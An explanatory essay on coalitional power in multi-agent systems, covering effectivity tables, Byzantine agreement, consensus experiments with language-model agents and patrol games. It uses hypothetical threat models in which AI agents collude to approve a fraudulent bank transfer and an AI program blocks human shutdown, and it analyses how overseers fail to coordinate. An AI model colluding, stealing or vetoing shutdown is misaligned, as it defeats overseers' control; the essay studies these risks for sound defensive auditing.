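# Why assuming perfect coordination is cautious about attackers and optimistic about defenders

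## What it means for a group to be able to force an outcome

In a multi-agent system, several agents, human or artificial, act separately, and their combined actions determine what happens. Examples include a voting committee and a company that runs a dozen AI programs alongside its staff. People who audit such systems for safety often ask which groups could bring about which results. For instance, they may ask whether three AI agents working together could pay out money without permission, or whether two human supervisors could always stop them. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have had a standard tool for such questions, a table that lists, for each group, the results it could guarantee if its members worked together perfectly.

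Real groups rarely coordinate perfectly. If a group is out to cause harm, assuming that it does overstates the threat, so an auditor who makes this mistake errs on the safe side. If the group is supposed to prevent harm, the same assumption overstates the protection, and people may rely on a safeguard that fails.

Here, a coalition is any group of agents treated as acting together, whether or not its members have agreed to anything. The attackers are the coalition that would cause the harm in question, and the defenders are the coalition that would prevent it. A joint strategy is a plan that gives each member of a coalition a part. The perfect-coordination assumption is that a coalition will find, agree on and carry out any joint strategy available to it.

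### The table of who can force what

To build the table, an auditor needs a list of the agents, the actions open to each of them, and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. Game theorists call this a game form. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) stresses that a game form leaves out the players' preferences. That suits an audit, because nobody can be sure what a coalition of AI agents will pursue.

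A coalition can force a set of outcomes if its members have some joint strategy that leads into that set whatever everybody else does. In symbols, write C for the coalition, X for the set of outcomes, and o(s, t) for the outcome when C plays the joint strategy s and all the other agents play t. Then C can force X exactly when

there is an s such that, for every t, o(s, t) lies in X.

The effectivity function lists, for each coalition, every set X that the coalition can force. Moulin and Peleg introduced it in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, to describe the blocking power of coalitions in voting committees.

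The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives an example from the Council of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so France, Germany and Italy together could force its adoption. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had five votes between them and could force only the trivial result that some outcome or other would occur. Luxembourg's vote never mattered for these proposals, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never total 11, the only total that one more vote would raise to 12. For proposals that came from elsewhere, the treaty also required at least four states in favour, so Luxembourg's vote could matter as the fourth.

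*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) builds a formal language called Coalition Logic on these tables. Its basic statement is that coalition C can guarantee that some condition holds. Two of the rules that such tables obey will matter later. Regularity means that if a coalition can force an outcome, the remaining agents cannot force its opposite. Superadditivity means that if one coalition can force X and a separate coalition can force Y, the two together can force both at once. In the formalism, merging takes no effort because the members simply play the two plans side by side.

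### What "some joint strategy" leaves out

Under the definition, a group can force an outcome if a winning combination of actions exists, even if the members don't know which combination it is, haven't settled on it, or aren't willing to play it. The definition therefore implicitly assumes perfect coordination, which a reader can easily miss.

*A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, 2007) points out that a working plan is enough for a single agent but may not be enough for a team. A team can have several incompatible working plans, and then no member can tell which part to play. According to the paper, Coalition Logic ignores this problem, and its results hold only if the members can communicate as much as they need to. A decade later, Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* stated the assumption explicitly. Each agent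 knows the intended moves of everyone in its own coalition, but not those of anyone outside it.

Coordination friction is a general name for anything that stops a coalition from using a joint strategy it has in principle. The main sorts are these:

- Missing information. In a shell game from *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015), one member of a team has seen which shell hides the ball but may not choose, and the other may choose but has not seen. They can win only if the knowledge gets across. Sometimes there is nothing to get across: Hawke describes two generals with a perfect line of communication who must attack when the enemy's guard changes, and neither knows when that is.
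- False beliefs. One of the generals wrongly thinks that her ally's army is useless and that her own can win alone. The joint attack would work, and she will not join it.
- No agreed plan. Both generals want to attack together, and each knows that the other wants it too, but they never fixed a time and cannot send word.
- No shared randomness, meaning no common random signal that lets members randomise together while staying unpredictable to outsiders. In a small team game in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021), such a signal doubles the team's expected winnings.
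- Conflicting incentives, with no means of enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Hawke observes that merely letting them talk would probably not produce cooperation. They would need binding commitments to a common goal.
- Unwillingness and rules. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, note that a joint action can be available to a coalition that does not know of it, does not want to perform it, or may not legally do so.
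- Lack of time. Hawke sets aside the case of agents who can communicate in principle but have no time to reach an agreement. For people who oversee fast software this may be the most ordinary friction of all.

Li and Ju also criticize a deeper assumption in the game form itself, which is that any two separate groups can combine any of their available actions, as the standard models allow. Suppose two operators share one key card. Each can open a door, but they cannot both do so at the same moment. An auditor who fills in the table from each person's separate abilities will then credit the pair with a joint action that is physically impossible.

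Frictions can also break the rule about mergers. In Hawke's logic for pairs who cannot communicate, two agents cannot always combine their abilities. We therefore cannot infer what a team of supervisors can do from what each member can do alone.

### Two switches and two approvals

Suppose two operators sit in separate rooms. Each has switches A and B and can pull one of them. The system shuts down only if both pull the same switch. Neither operator can force anything alone. Together they can force a shutdown through either of two joint strategies, both pulling A or both pulling B. So the pair's row in the effectivity table correctly contains "shutdown".

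If the operators have no telephone and nobody wrote down which switch to use, each picks at random. Two of the four equally likely combinations match, so the system keeps running half the time.

The second version has the same structure. Two AI agents at a bank can each approve a large transfer under one of two reference codes, and the bank's software releases the money only if both agents use the same code. The transfer would be a theft. Again, neither agent can force anything alone, but the pair can force the theft. If they choose codes at random without a plan, they succeed half the time.

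| Pair | Entry in the effectivity table | Success without a plan | Result of trusting the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators | can force shutdown | 1 in 2 | a safeguard looks twice as reliable as it is |
| Two AI agents | can force the theft | 1 in 2 | a threat looks twice as potent as it is |

The arithmetic is the same for both groups, but the mistakes have very different consequences. An auditor who overrates the AI agents' coordination may spend money on a control that was less urgent than it seemed, while one who overrates the operators' coordination approves a shutdown procedure that fails half the time.

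Ghaderi and colleagues have a stricter test that detects this problem. Each member drops any option that is worse than another of its options, given what it believes about its teammates, and the members repeat this until nothing more drops out. The team counts as able only if every combination of the surviving options works. With two switches, nothing drops out because A is exactly as good as B. Choosing A in one room and B in the other fails, so the operators do not have joint ability in this sense. If switch B is removed from both rooms, they do. Real defenders can therefore gain power by having fewer options, even though taking an option away from a coalition can never add to its row in the effectivity table.

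The figure of one half holds only when at least one member picks by a fair coin. If both lean towards A and pull it with probability 0.9, they match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If one leans towards A and the other just as strongly towards B, they match only 18 percent of the time. The economist Thomas Schelling called options that stand out in this way focal points, and language models may have focal points of their own. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with one another and with people on tasks of this kind, and warns that humans and AI may fail to coordinate when different options stand out to them and they can exchange few messages. Two copies of one model would plausibly lean the same way, but a human supervisor and an AI monitor might not.

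Repeated attempts also matter. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) makes explicit that Coalition Logic covers a single step of interaction. If the two AI agents can file again after every mismatch and nobody notices, choosing at random gets them a match within five rounds about 97 percent of the time. It would therefore be rash to rely on "one half" in the attackers' row. Writing "can force the theft" is crude, but it can't understate what the agents can do, even if they have a lucky habit or get extra attempts.

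### Why the assumption gives an upper bound

This last point follows from monotonicity and holds for any coalition. The members of a real coalition may be unable to carry out some of the joint strategies it has in principle, because of what they know, what they have agreed or what they are willing to do. These frictions only remove strategies, so a perfectly coordinated coalition has every strategy that the real one has. It can therefore force any outcome the real one can, by using the same strategy.

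Perfect coordination therefore gives an upper bound on power, meaning that the coalition's real power cannot exceed it. If the idealised table shows that attackers cannot force harm, then the real attackers cannot either, because every strategy on their usable list is also on their full list. But if the table shows that defenders can force safety, the real defenders may still be unable to, because the strategy that forces it may be missing from their usable list, as with the two operators. Showing that the real defenders can force safety requires a lower bound, which their real power cannot fall below. Verification researchers have separate methods for computing the two bounds.

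*Beyond Ability: A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) establishes that if a coalition cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller coalition within it can either, and that a coalition unable to ensure a broad outcome cannot ensure any narrower one. An auditor who shows that ten attacking agents together cannot force "some unauthorised payment" has therefore also shown that no pair or trio among them can, and that they cannot force any particular unauthorised payment.

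The bound holds only if the auditor has listed every possible action. Assuming perfect coordination already accounts for any secret message channel between the attackers, but it doesn't account for gaps in the auditor's understanding of the system. If the auditor missed an action, such as a third way to file an approval, the bound can fail.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) explicitly uses the attackers' half of the argument. It analyses the protection of language models as a game between one attacker and one defender, although real attackers may be several. To justify this, it proves that a fully coordinated team and a single attacker are interchangeable. The proof assumes that the team members share a goal, see the same public history and all observe a common random signal before play begins. A single attacker who chooses all their actions could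 then do anything the team can do together. Conversely, the team can reproduce anything the single attacker might do, including any pattern of randomisation, if the signal specifies the whole joint action and each member plays its own part. Against any given defender, the worst-case chance of failure is therefore the same in both games.

The proof relies on the signal. Without it, the members can only randomise independently, which gives them a smaller range of behaviour. La Malfa and colleagues can assume full coordination without weakening their worst-case guarantee, because a defender that is safe against the fully coordinated team is also safe against any team that coordinates less well. Their game has only one defender, so the question of whether several defenders could coordinate never arises. Modelling a group of human overseers as one person would err in the opposite direction, because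 it could overstate what the defenders can do.

### A reply to every attack, or one plan against all of them

The audit's claim that "attackers cannot force harm" is sound, but it is weaker than it seems. Attackers can force harm if they have an attack plan that works against every defence. If they cannot, each attack plan has some defence that would stop it, but the defence may be different for each plan. The claim that "defenders can force safety" is stronger because it requires the defenders to have one feasible plan that works against every attack.

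Aumann (1961) drew this distinction in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. A coalition is α-effective for a result if it has a single joint strategy that secures the result whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for anything the others do, it has some joint strategy that secures the result. In the β case, Aumann explains, the others "cannot effectively prevent" the coalition from succeeding, but the strategy it needs may depend on theirs. Aumann stated this for payoffs and allowed randomised strategies, but the order of the two choices is what matters here. An audit showing that attackers cannot force harm establishes that the defenders are β-effective for safety, though people tend to take it to mean that they are α-effective.

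In the switch example, suppose an attacker can jam either A or B in both rooms at the same moment as the operators pull. The system shuts down only if both operators pull the switch that still works. The attacker cannot force the system to keep running, because if the attacker jams A, the operators could both pull B, and if the attacker jams B, they could both pull A. An auditor could truthfully report this, yet the operators have no plan that guarantees shutdown, because whichever switch they choose may be the jammed one. If the attacker chooses at random, operators who follow a common random signal succeed half the time, and operators who each toss their own coin succeed a quarter of the time.

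Having a reply to every attack keeps the defenders safe only if they can find out which attack is under way before they must act, work out the reply that fits it, and get every member to play its part. Kroupa and Teheux show how a game form can represent the first of these conditions. When one player moves after seeing the other's choice, its strategy is a list of replies, one for each move it might see. If both operators can see which switch the attacker has jammed, "pull the one that still works" is a single joint strategy, and it forces shutdown. Good monitoring can therefore make the strong claim true when the weak one is. But both operators have to see the same thing in time to act, and in a larger system the defenders will usually have to agree on one of several sensible replies. An auditor who infers "we are safe" from "attackers cannot force harm" is assuming, without checking, that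 the defenders meet all these conditions.

The zero-failure guarantee that La Malfa and colleagues study is the strong claim. It requires a single defender strategy, fixed in advance, that works against anything the attacker does and relies only on information the defender actually has.

The gap between the two claims leaves room for contested outcomes, which nobody can show either side able to force or to prevent. Some systems have none. In the Council of the European Economic Community, a coalition could force the adoption of a Commission proposal exactly when the countries outside it had fewer than six votes; otherwise, those countries could block it. Game theorists call such a game form determined. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) states the precise condition for two players, which is that for every set of outcomes, either player 1 can force it or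 player 2 can force everything outside it. It is not enough that for every set some player can force either the set or its complement, so an auditor has to check whether the attackers can force harm and whether the defenders can force safety.

Matching pennies is the textbook case where the condition fails. Two players each show a coin, one wins if the faces match and the other if they differ, and neither can guarantee a win. Wang uses it to illustrate what he calls full inability, where a coalition can force neither a result nor its opposite. If one side has full control over a question, the other is fully unable, but making the attackers fully unable does not give the defenders control. Wang would still like containment systems to make AI fully unable on critical questions, since a system that cannot force a breach might be able to force the absence of one and use that as leverage. This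 worry sounds a little strained for a breach but is easier to see for a shutdown. An AI program that cannot shut the system down but can stop anyone else from doing so has a veto, and an audit that checks only what the program can switch off will miss it.

When an outcome is contested, the defenders may still be able to guarantee part of it. Kroupa and Teheux replace the table's yes-or-no entries with degrees of power from 0 to 1. A coalition's degree of power is the best score it can secure in the worst case. For example, operators who cannot guarantee a full shutdown may be able to guarantee that the system slows down. If a slowdown scores one half, their degree of power is one half.

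Frictions make the contested region larger than it is in the idealised table. For the original version of the switches, with no attacker and no jamming, the table lists shutdown as an outcome the operators can force. Without an agreed plan they cannot guarantee it, and nobody else can guarantee the opposite, so shutdown is contested. With the two approvals, the AI agents could commit the theft if they coordinated perfectly. The real agents might fail, but until somebody shows that they must, or that the bank can stop them every time, the theft is contested too, and a cautious auditor will plan for it as something that could happen.

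## Byzantine agreement: faulty machines treated as one opponent

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have treated the two sides unequally for more than forty years. They guard against a bad processor by running several and taking a majority vote, which works only if all the good processors start from the same input. A faulty part can spoil this by sending different values to different processors. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, recast the difficulty as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

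- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure exactly, while traitors may do anything. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, describes this as a game between the loyal machines and a single adversary, who picks the machines to corrupt and then makes all their moves. The model therefore assumes that the attackers coordinate perfectly. The defenders must coordinate through messages that the protocol specifies, and somebody has to prove that those messages are enough. Such a proof gives a lower bound on the defenders' power, which the idealised effectivity table cannot provide.

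The model is optimistic about the defenders in assuming that a loyal machine carries out its instructions correctly. This assumption is reasonable for a working processor, but less obviously so for a machine whose owner would gain by cheating, or for a language model.

### Three machines, then four

Take a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor among the three, and unsigned messages, so that a traitor can misreport what it heard.

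1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. Now let the commander be the traitor, ordering Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so it must attack again.
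3. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. For all it knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying. By the same reasoning it must retreat.
4. Two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things, which breaks the first condition.

Further messages do not help if the traitor lies consistently. This argument is informal, and Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of such arguments because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. However, a rigorous proof from 1980 confirms the conclusion.

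Tolerating f faults takes at least 3f + 1 machines. To see why, suppose six generals could reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then each simulate two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two simulated generals, so the loyal generals would still agree. But this is impossible, because three generals cannot guarantee agreement when one is a traitor. The argument treats the two simulated traitors as one opponent, since a single traitor controls both.

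With four machines, one extra round of messages is enough to handle one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of its three values, or retreats if there is no majority. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", the three loyal lieutenants swap these values honestly, end up with the same list, and all attack. To handle more traitors, the lieutenants repeat the relaying in a nested way, and the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four machines and one traitor to 156 for seven machines and two traitors.

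Signatures make it possible for three generals to cope with one traitor. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a lieutenant can show the others exactly what the commander signed. Lamport and colleagues still let traitors forge one another's signatures, which leaves them free to collude.

### What loyal machines cannot guarantee

Defenders can fail to coordinate even when all of them are loyal. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals win only if they attack together. They start with no plan, and the enemy may capture their messenger. General A sends "attack at dawn". If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each message that arrives adds a level of "A knows that B knows", but the generals never reach common knowledge, where each knows the plan, knows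 that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses proved in 1990 that if messages can be delayed without limit, then under any protocol it never becomes common knowledge that a message has arrived, even if every message does. They also proved that generals who must be certain of never attacking alone need common knowledge of the attack, so such generals never attack. The result depends on requiring certainty, since generals who could accept a small risk might send twenty messengers. Halpern explains that computer scientists usually leave out the probability of losing a message because nobody can estimate it well. For instance, messages often get lost through congestion, which is very hard to predict.

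A second limit applies to asynchronous systems, where machines and messages may take arbitrarily long. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in such a system if even one machine may crash, because the others can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. Protocols that make random choices can still reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

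Timing assumptions bring the guarantee back. In 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks where a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it, or where a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. Their protocols never let two correct machines decide differently, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once the network settles down. The number of machines needed to tolerate two faults then depends on both the fault and the network:

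| Fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holding only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines crash | no spare machines needed | 5 | no deterministic protocol |
| Two machines lie, messages signed | no spare machines needed | 7 | no deterministic protocol |
| Two machines lie, messages unsigned | 7 | 7 | no deterministic protocol |

In the middle column, which is closest to a real network, caution requires two extra machines. The assumption that faulty machines conspire doesn't explain all of this increase. With a single fault, caution still requires four machines instead of three, although a lone faulty machine has no other to conspire with. A guarantee without exceptions also has to cover every combination of false messages, including those that two unconnected faulty machines might produce by accident. Assuming a conspiracy therefore adds little to the number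 of machines needed until the designer starts considering how likely each combination is.

### The objection that faults rarely conspire

*XFT* (2015) argues that the classical adversary, who controls the faulty machines and the whole network in a coordinated way, is stronger than anything people observe in deployed systems, and that the extra overhead of defending against it has kept practitioners from adopting Byzantine protocols. The paper proposes an alternative for settings such as data centres spread over several continents, where an attacker would struggle to corrupt machines and cut enough network links at the same time.

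In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues raised a different objection, about how the classical model treats the honest side. They were designing a service in which people back up one another's files, for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. Any student might be tempted to drop other people's files to save disk space. If every selfish student counts as a traitor, the traitors may well exceed a third of the group, and the classical guarantee no longer holds. The BAR model therefore distinguishes Byzantine machines, which may do anything, from altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational ones, which deviate only when it benefits them.

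Aiyer and colleagues then design a protocol that does not rely on any altruists, so it has to make honesty worthwhile. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, it has produced signed evidence against itself, and the others can punish it. Machines that respond late have to do extra work as a penance.

But they are just as cautious about attackers as the classical model. One adversary coordinates all the Byzantine machines, and selfish machines that collude count as Byzantine. At most (n − 2)/3 of the n machines may be Byzantine, so tolerating two requires eight machines, one more than the classical minimum. For the 500 students the limit is 166, so the guarantee would no longer apply if 200 of them agreed to drop everyone else's files, even though each is only selfish.

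Lamport and colleagues had answered the practitioners at the end of their paper, arguing that protocols that use fewer resources depend on assumptions about how machines fail, and that a system needing extremely high reliability cannot rely on those assumptions. Halpern adds that a malicious agent's goals are usually unknown, so designers prefer guarantees that hold whatever the goals are. This reply is convincing for deliberate attacks and less so for worn-out hardware. In either case, the bound f remains an assumption. Correlated failure, such as one software bug that disables every copy of a program, can violate it without any conspiracy.

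### Language models as the generals

Unlike a processor following its protocol, a language model asked in writing to cooperate may not do so. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. The groups succeeded in 41.6 percent of the 600 runs without traitors. The success rate was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two small models, and 15.8 percent for the smaller. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen.

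Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to groups of eight honest agents, and success fell further. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong value. This was partly due to the rules, which required two thirds of all agents to vote to stop, so four traitors could stall the group unless all eight honest agents voted to stop. Yet these traitors were weaker than Lamport's, because they had to send everyone the same message. Whether a stall is harmless depends on what happens by default. If overseers must agree before they can shut a system down, a stall leaves the system running.

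Even with no traitors present, Qwen3-14B groups succeeded less often when the instructions mentioned that traitors might exist (59.1 percent of runs, against 75.4 percent without the warning). El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, saw something similar in a game where four agents do well only if all of them cooperate. When agents could hear only their two neighbours, all four cooperated in 5 percent of rounds if they knew about the restriction, and in every round if they didn't. The instructions that left out the restriction also left out the number of players, so knowing about the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

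El Mir and colleagues also planted an agent that always promised to cooperate and never did. The rules of the game then made success impossible, so the group's total failure is uninformative. The honest agents' choices are more informative, with 98 percent cooperative in the first round and 43 percent in the second. Many agents kept cooperating without any benefit, although the safe option gave the same reward whatever the others did.

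Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared groups of language-model agents with the classical bound. By that bound, fifteen honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven traitors if they follow a suitable protocol. Fifteen agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, were only advised to move towards the bulk of the proposals. In one setting, they agreed in seven of ten runs with no traitors, one of ten with two traitors and three of ten with four.

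Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, software sorts them and discards as many from each end as there are traitors. The groups now agreed in all ten runs with two or four traitors, and also when the filter allowed for six traitors but there were fewer. This is useful because a defender rarely knows the exact number.

The experiment treats the two sides much as the theory does. The experimenters gave the traitors a joint plan in which some pushed values high and others pushed them low. But the plan was crude, and the filter is designed to remove extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a traitor who stayed within the range of honest values might get past it. The perfect score therefore holds only for this attack, and the filtered group might do worse against another.

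Some results look much better for the defenders. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested networks of seven agents on school mathematics problems and found that language-model agents often held up with six malicious members. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers lieutenants who cannot check whether "attack" was the real order. An agent can work out a sum for itself, and defenders who can each verify the answer need much less coordination.

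Newer models also coordinate far better than the small ones. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and rewarded them only if all chose the same colour, with half preferring red and half blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol groups agreed in 129 of 180 games. In the same six set-ups, six older open models agreed in 2 of 1,080. The newer model still failed in all 30 games where the network consisted of nine tight clusters and the agents could not send messages.

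Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave groups of GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 agents a staffing problem in which each of four members held one private fact. The groups reached accurate agreement in 220 of 240 runs when members shared explanations, and in 8 of 240 when they shared only numbers. On a second task, where six agents had to spot a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, groups that shared explanations reached accurate agreement in only 92 of 240 runs. Gao never asked the agents to agree, which may have lowered the counts. Neither experiment included a traitor, so an auditor can't use them to tell how a group of current models would cope with one.

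Defenders don't have to rely on what their agents improvise. They can give the agents a protocol, and AI can now help write it. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent designed a new agreement protocol for replicated databases and produced a machine-checked proof of its safety, in about 24 hours and for roughly $200. The same method found four previously unreported safety flaws in existing protocols. The proof shows that the replicas never contradict one another, but it does not yet cover liveness, the guarantee that requests eventually go through. Most of the ETH Zurich groups failed because they lost liveness.

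## Patrol games: guards who cannot synchronise and attackers who can

A protocol gives loyal machines an agreed plan and the messages to carry it out. Guards on patrol must also keep the attacker from predicting their movements, because an attacker who learns a fixed plan can go where the guards aren't. They have to do this while still being able to predict one another's movements.

Researchers study this problem with security games. A defender has more targets than its guards can cover at once, so it assigns them by a randomised rule. The attacker watches until it learns the rule, though not where the guards will be on a given day, and then attacks the target that suits it best. A target's coverage is the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes. US agencies have used such models to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston, among other places.

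*Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that earlier work had assumed a single agency controlled all the guards, even when it allowed several attackers to work together. That work therefore assumed perfect coordination on both sides. At the port of New York, however, the Coast Guard and various police departments each schedule their own boats. The survey *Information Security Games* (2021) describes a similar gap in computer security, where researchers rarely model the overhead of communication between groups of defenders.

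### Two guards who must meet at the same gate

Suppose two guards and an attacker each pick one of two gates, and both guards are needed to stop an attack. If the guards always go to gate 1, the attacker uses gate 2, so the guards have to randomise.

Shared randomness makes this easy. The guards toss one coin that the attacker cannot see, and both go to gate 1 on heads and gate 2 on tails. Whichever gate the attacker picks, both guards are there half the time. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they are both at the attacked gate only a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2). These are the same odds as for the two operators facing a random jammer.

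No other pair of separate rules does better. If the guards go to gate 1 with probabilities p and q, they stop an attack there with probability pq, and an attack on gate 2 with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller one is therefore at most 1/4, and an attacker who knows the rules will choose the gate where the guards are less likely to stop the attack.

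Von Stengel and Koller introduced the general concept, the team-maxmin equilibrium, in 1997. It gives the best result a team can guarantee when its members share a goal and can agree beforehand on how each will randomise, but must make their random draws separately. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) compares this with what the team could guarantee if a device drew the whole joint action and told each member their part. In the two-gate game, the device doubles what the team can guarantee.

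The factor can be much larger in a game with m gates and n players, one attacker and n − 1 guards, where stopping an attack requires all the guards.

- With shared randomness, all the guards go to one randomly chosen gate, which is the attacked one with probability 1/m.
- Without it, each guard is at the attacked gate with probability 1/m, so all of them are there with probability 1/m^(n−1).
- The ratio of the two is m^(n−2).

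For four guards and three gates, n is 5 and the ratio is 3³ = 27. The guards stop one attack in 3 if they can synchronise and one in 81 if they can't. If the rule requires a fifth guard, the synchronised team still stops one attack in 3, but the unsynchronised team stops only one in 243.

Basilico and colleagues also proved that no game of this size can be worse. Their proof starts from the best synchronised plan. The first guard visits each gate as often as the plan requires, and every other guard chooses with equal probability among the gates they might visit under the plan. Each of these n − 2 guards has at most m gates to choose from, so every combination in the plan still comes up with at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original probability. If payoffs are never negative, the team keeps at least that share of its guarantee.

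Even the figure of one quarter depends on the guards having agreed on good rules. Suppose both stand at gate 1 while the attacker uses gate 2. Every attack succeeds, and neither guard can help by moving alone, because gate 2 also needs two guards. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

On average the loss is far smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, 100 for each size, and found that for teams of two the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. But random payoffs seldom reward an exact match, which is the only thing rewarded under a rule that two people must act together. An auditor assessing such a rule should therefore expect a loss closer to the worst case than to this average.

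The optimistic figure is also easier to compute, so an analyst short of time could easily end up reporting it. Standard linear programming finds the best synchronised plan, but finding the best separate rules is hard even for a fixed number of players. With an hour per game, the best solver that Basilico and colleagues tried generally found exact answers for two teammates with up to 15 actions each, and for three or four teammates with only five.

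### When dividing the gates in advance is enough

Some teams don't need shared randomness. Suppose two guards protect four gates, and one guard is enough to stop an attack. If each guard independently picks one of the four gates at random, both miss the attacked gate with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so they cover it with probability 7/16. This is slightly below 1/2 because they sometimes pick the same gate.

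The guards can avoid this with one conversation beforehand. One guard takes gates 1 and 2, the other takes gates 3 and 4, and each tosses a separate coin to choose which of their two gates to cover. Every gate then has a guard half the time. A perfectly synchronised pair could do no better, because two guards can never be at more than two of the four gates.

Guarding without coordination is harder when the guards' areas overlap. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three equally valuable targets stand in a row. One guard can reach the left and middle targets, and the other can reach the middle and right ones. With a joint schedule, they can cover each target two days in three. Without one, the best they can do is for each to guard their own outer target with probability p and the middle target otherwise. The middle is then open only when both guards are at their outer targets, so it is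 covered with probability 1 − p². All three targets are covered equally when p = 1 − p², which gives a coverage of about 0.618, roughly 7 percent less than with the joint schedule.

Jiang and colleagues define the price of miscoordination as the largest possible ratio of the synchronised result to the best unsynchronised one. They proved that when targets are identical and one guard is enough to protect each, this ratio lies between 4/3 and e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The upper limit comes from letting each guard keep their own share of the joint schedule but draw their days separately. The guards will sometimes overlap, but every target keeps at least 63 percent of its coverage.

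If any one guard can stop an attack and the targets are identical, the lack of shared randomness causes a loss of at most about 37 percent, far less than the factor of 27. If every guard is needed to stop it, the possible loss multiplies with each guard added. When people oversee a system, I expect it matters a great deal whether any one of them can halt it or all of them must act together.

With unequal targets, the ratio between what guards can achieve with and without a common coin has no upper limit. In the same row of three, suppose the attacker values the middle target so highly that only near-constant coverage will keep it away, and that any attack there, even a failed one, is worth 0 to the guards. At either outer target, a foiled attack is worth x to them and a successful one is worth 1, with x above 1. Guards with a common coin can take turns, so that one is always in the middle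 and the other is at their own outer target. Each outer target then has a guard half the time, and the result is worth (x + 1)/2. Without the coin, one guard has to stay in the middle, which leaves an outer target always open, and the result is worth only 1. The ratio is therefore (x + 1)/2, which grows without limit as x does.

Choosing the best separate rules already takes some coordination, since somebody has to choose them together. Jiang and colleagues therefore also modelled agencies that commit one after another, each planning as if the later ones did not exist. Suppose there are two sets of nine identical targets. The first agency can cover either all of set one or any single target in set two, and the second agency can do the reverse. Together they could cover all eighteen targets all the time. But the agency that commits first spreads its effort evenly over its ten options, so it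 covers each target one tenth of the time. The other then does the same, so no target is covered more than one fifth of the time.

To see how large the losses might be in practice, the researchers simulated two patrol boats with different home bases on a map of the port of Boston. They varied how long the boats could stay out and drew random target values 100 times for each setting. The table gives the highest average ratios of synchronised to unsynchronised results.

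| Values of the targets | Best separate rules | Agencies commit in turn, worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar | 1.038 | 1.749 |
| Shared targets far more attractive to the attacker | 1.434 | 3.347 |

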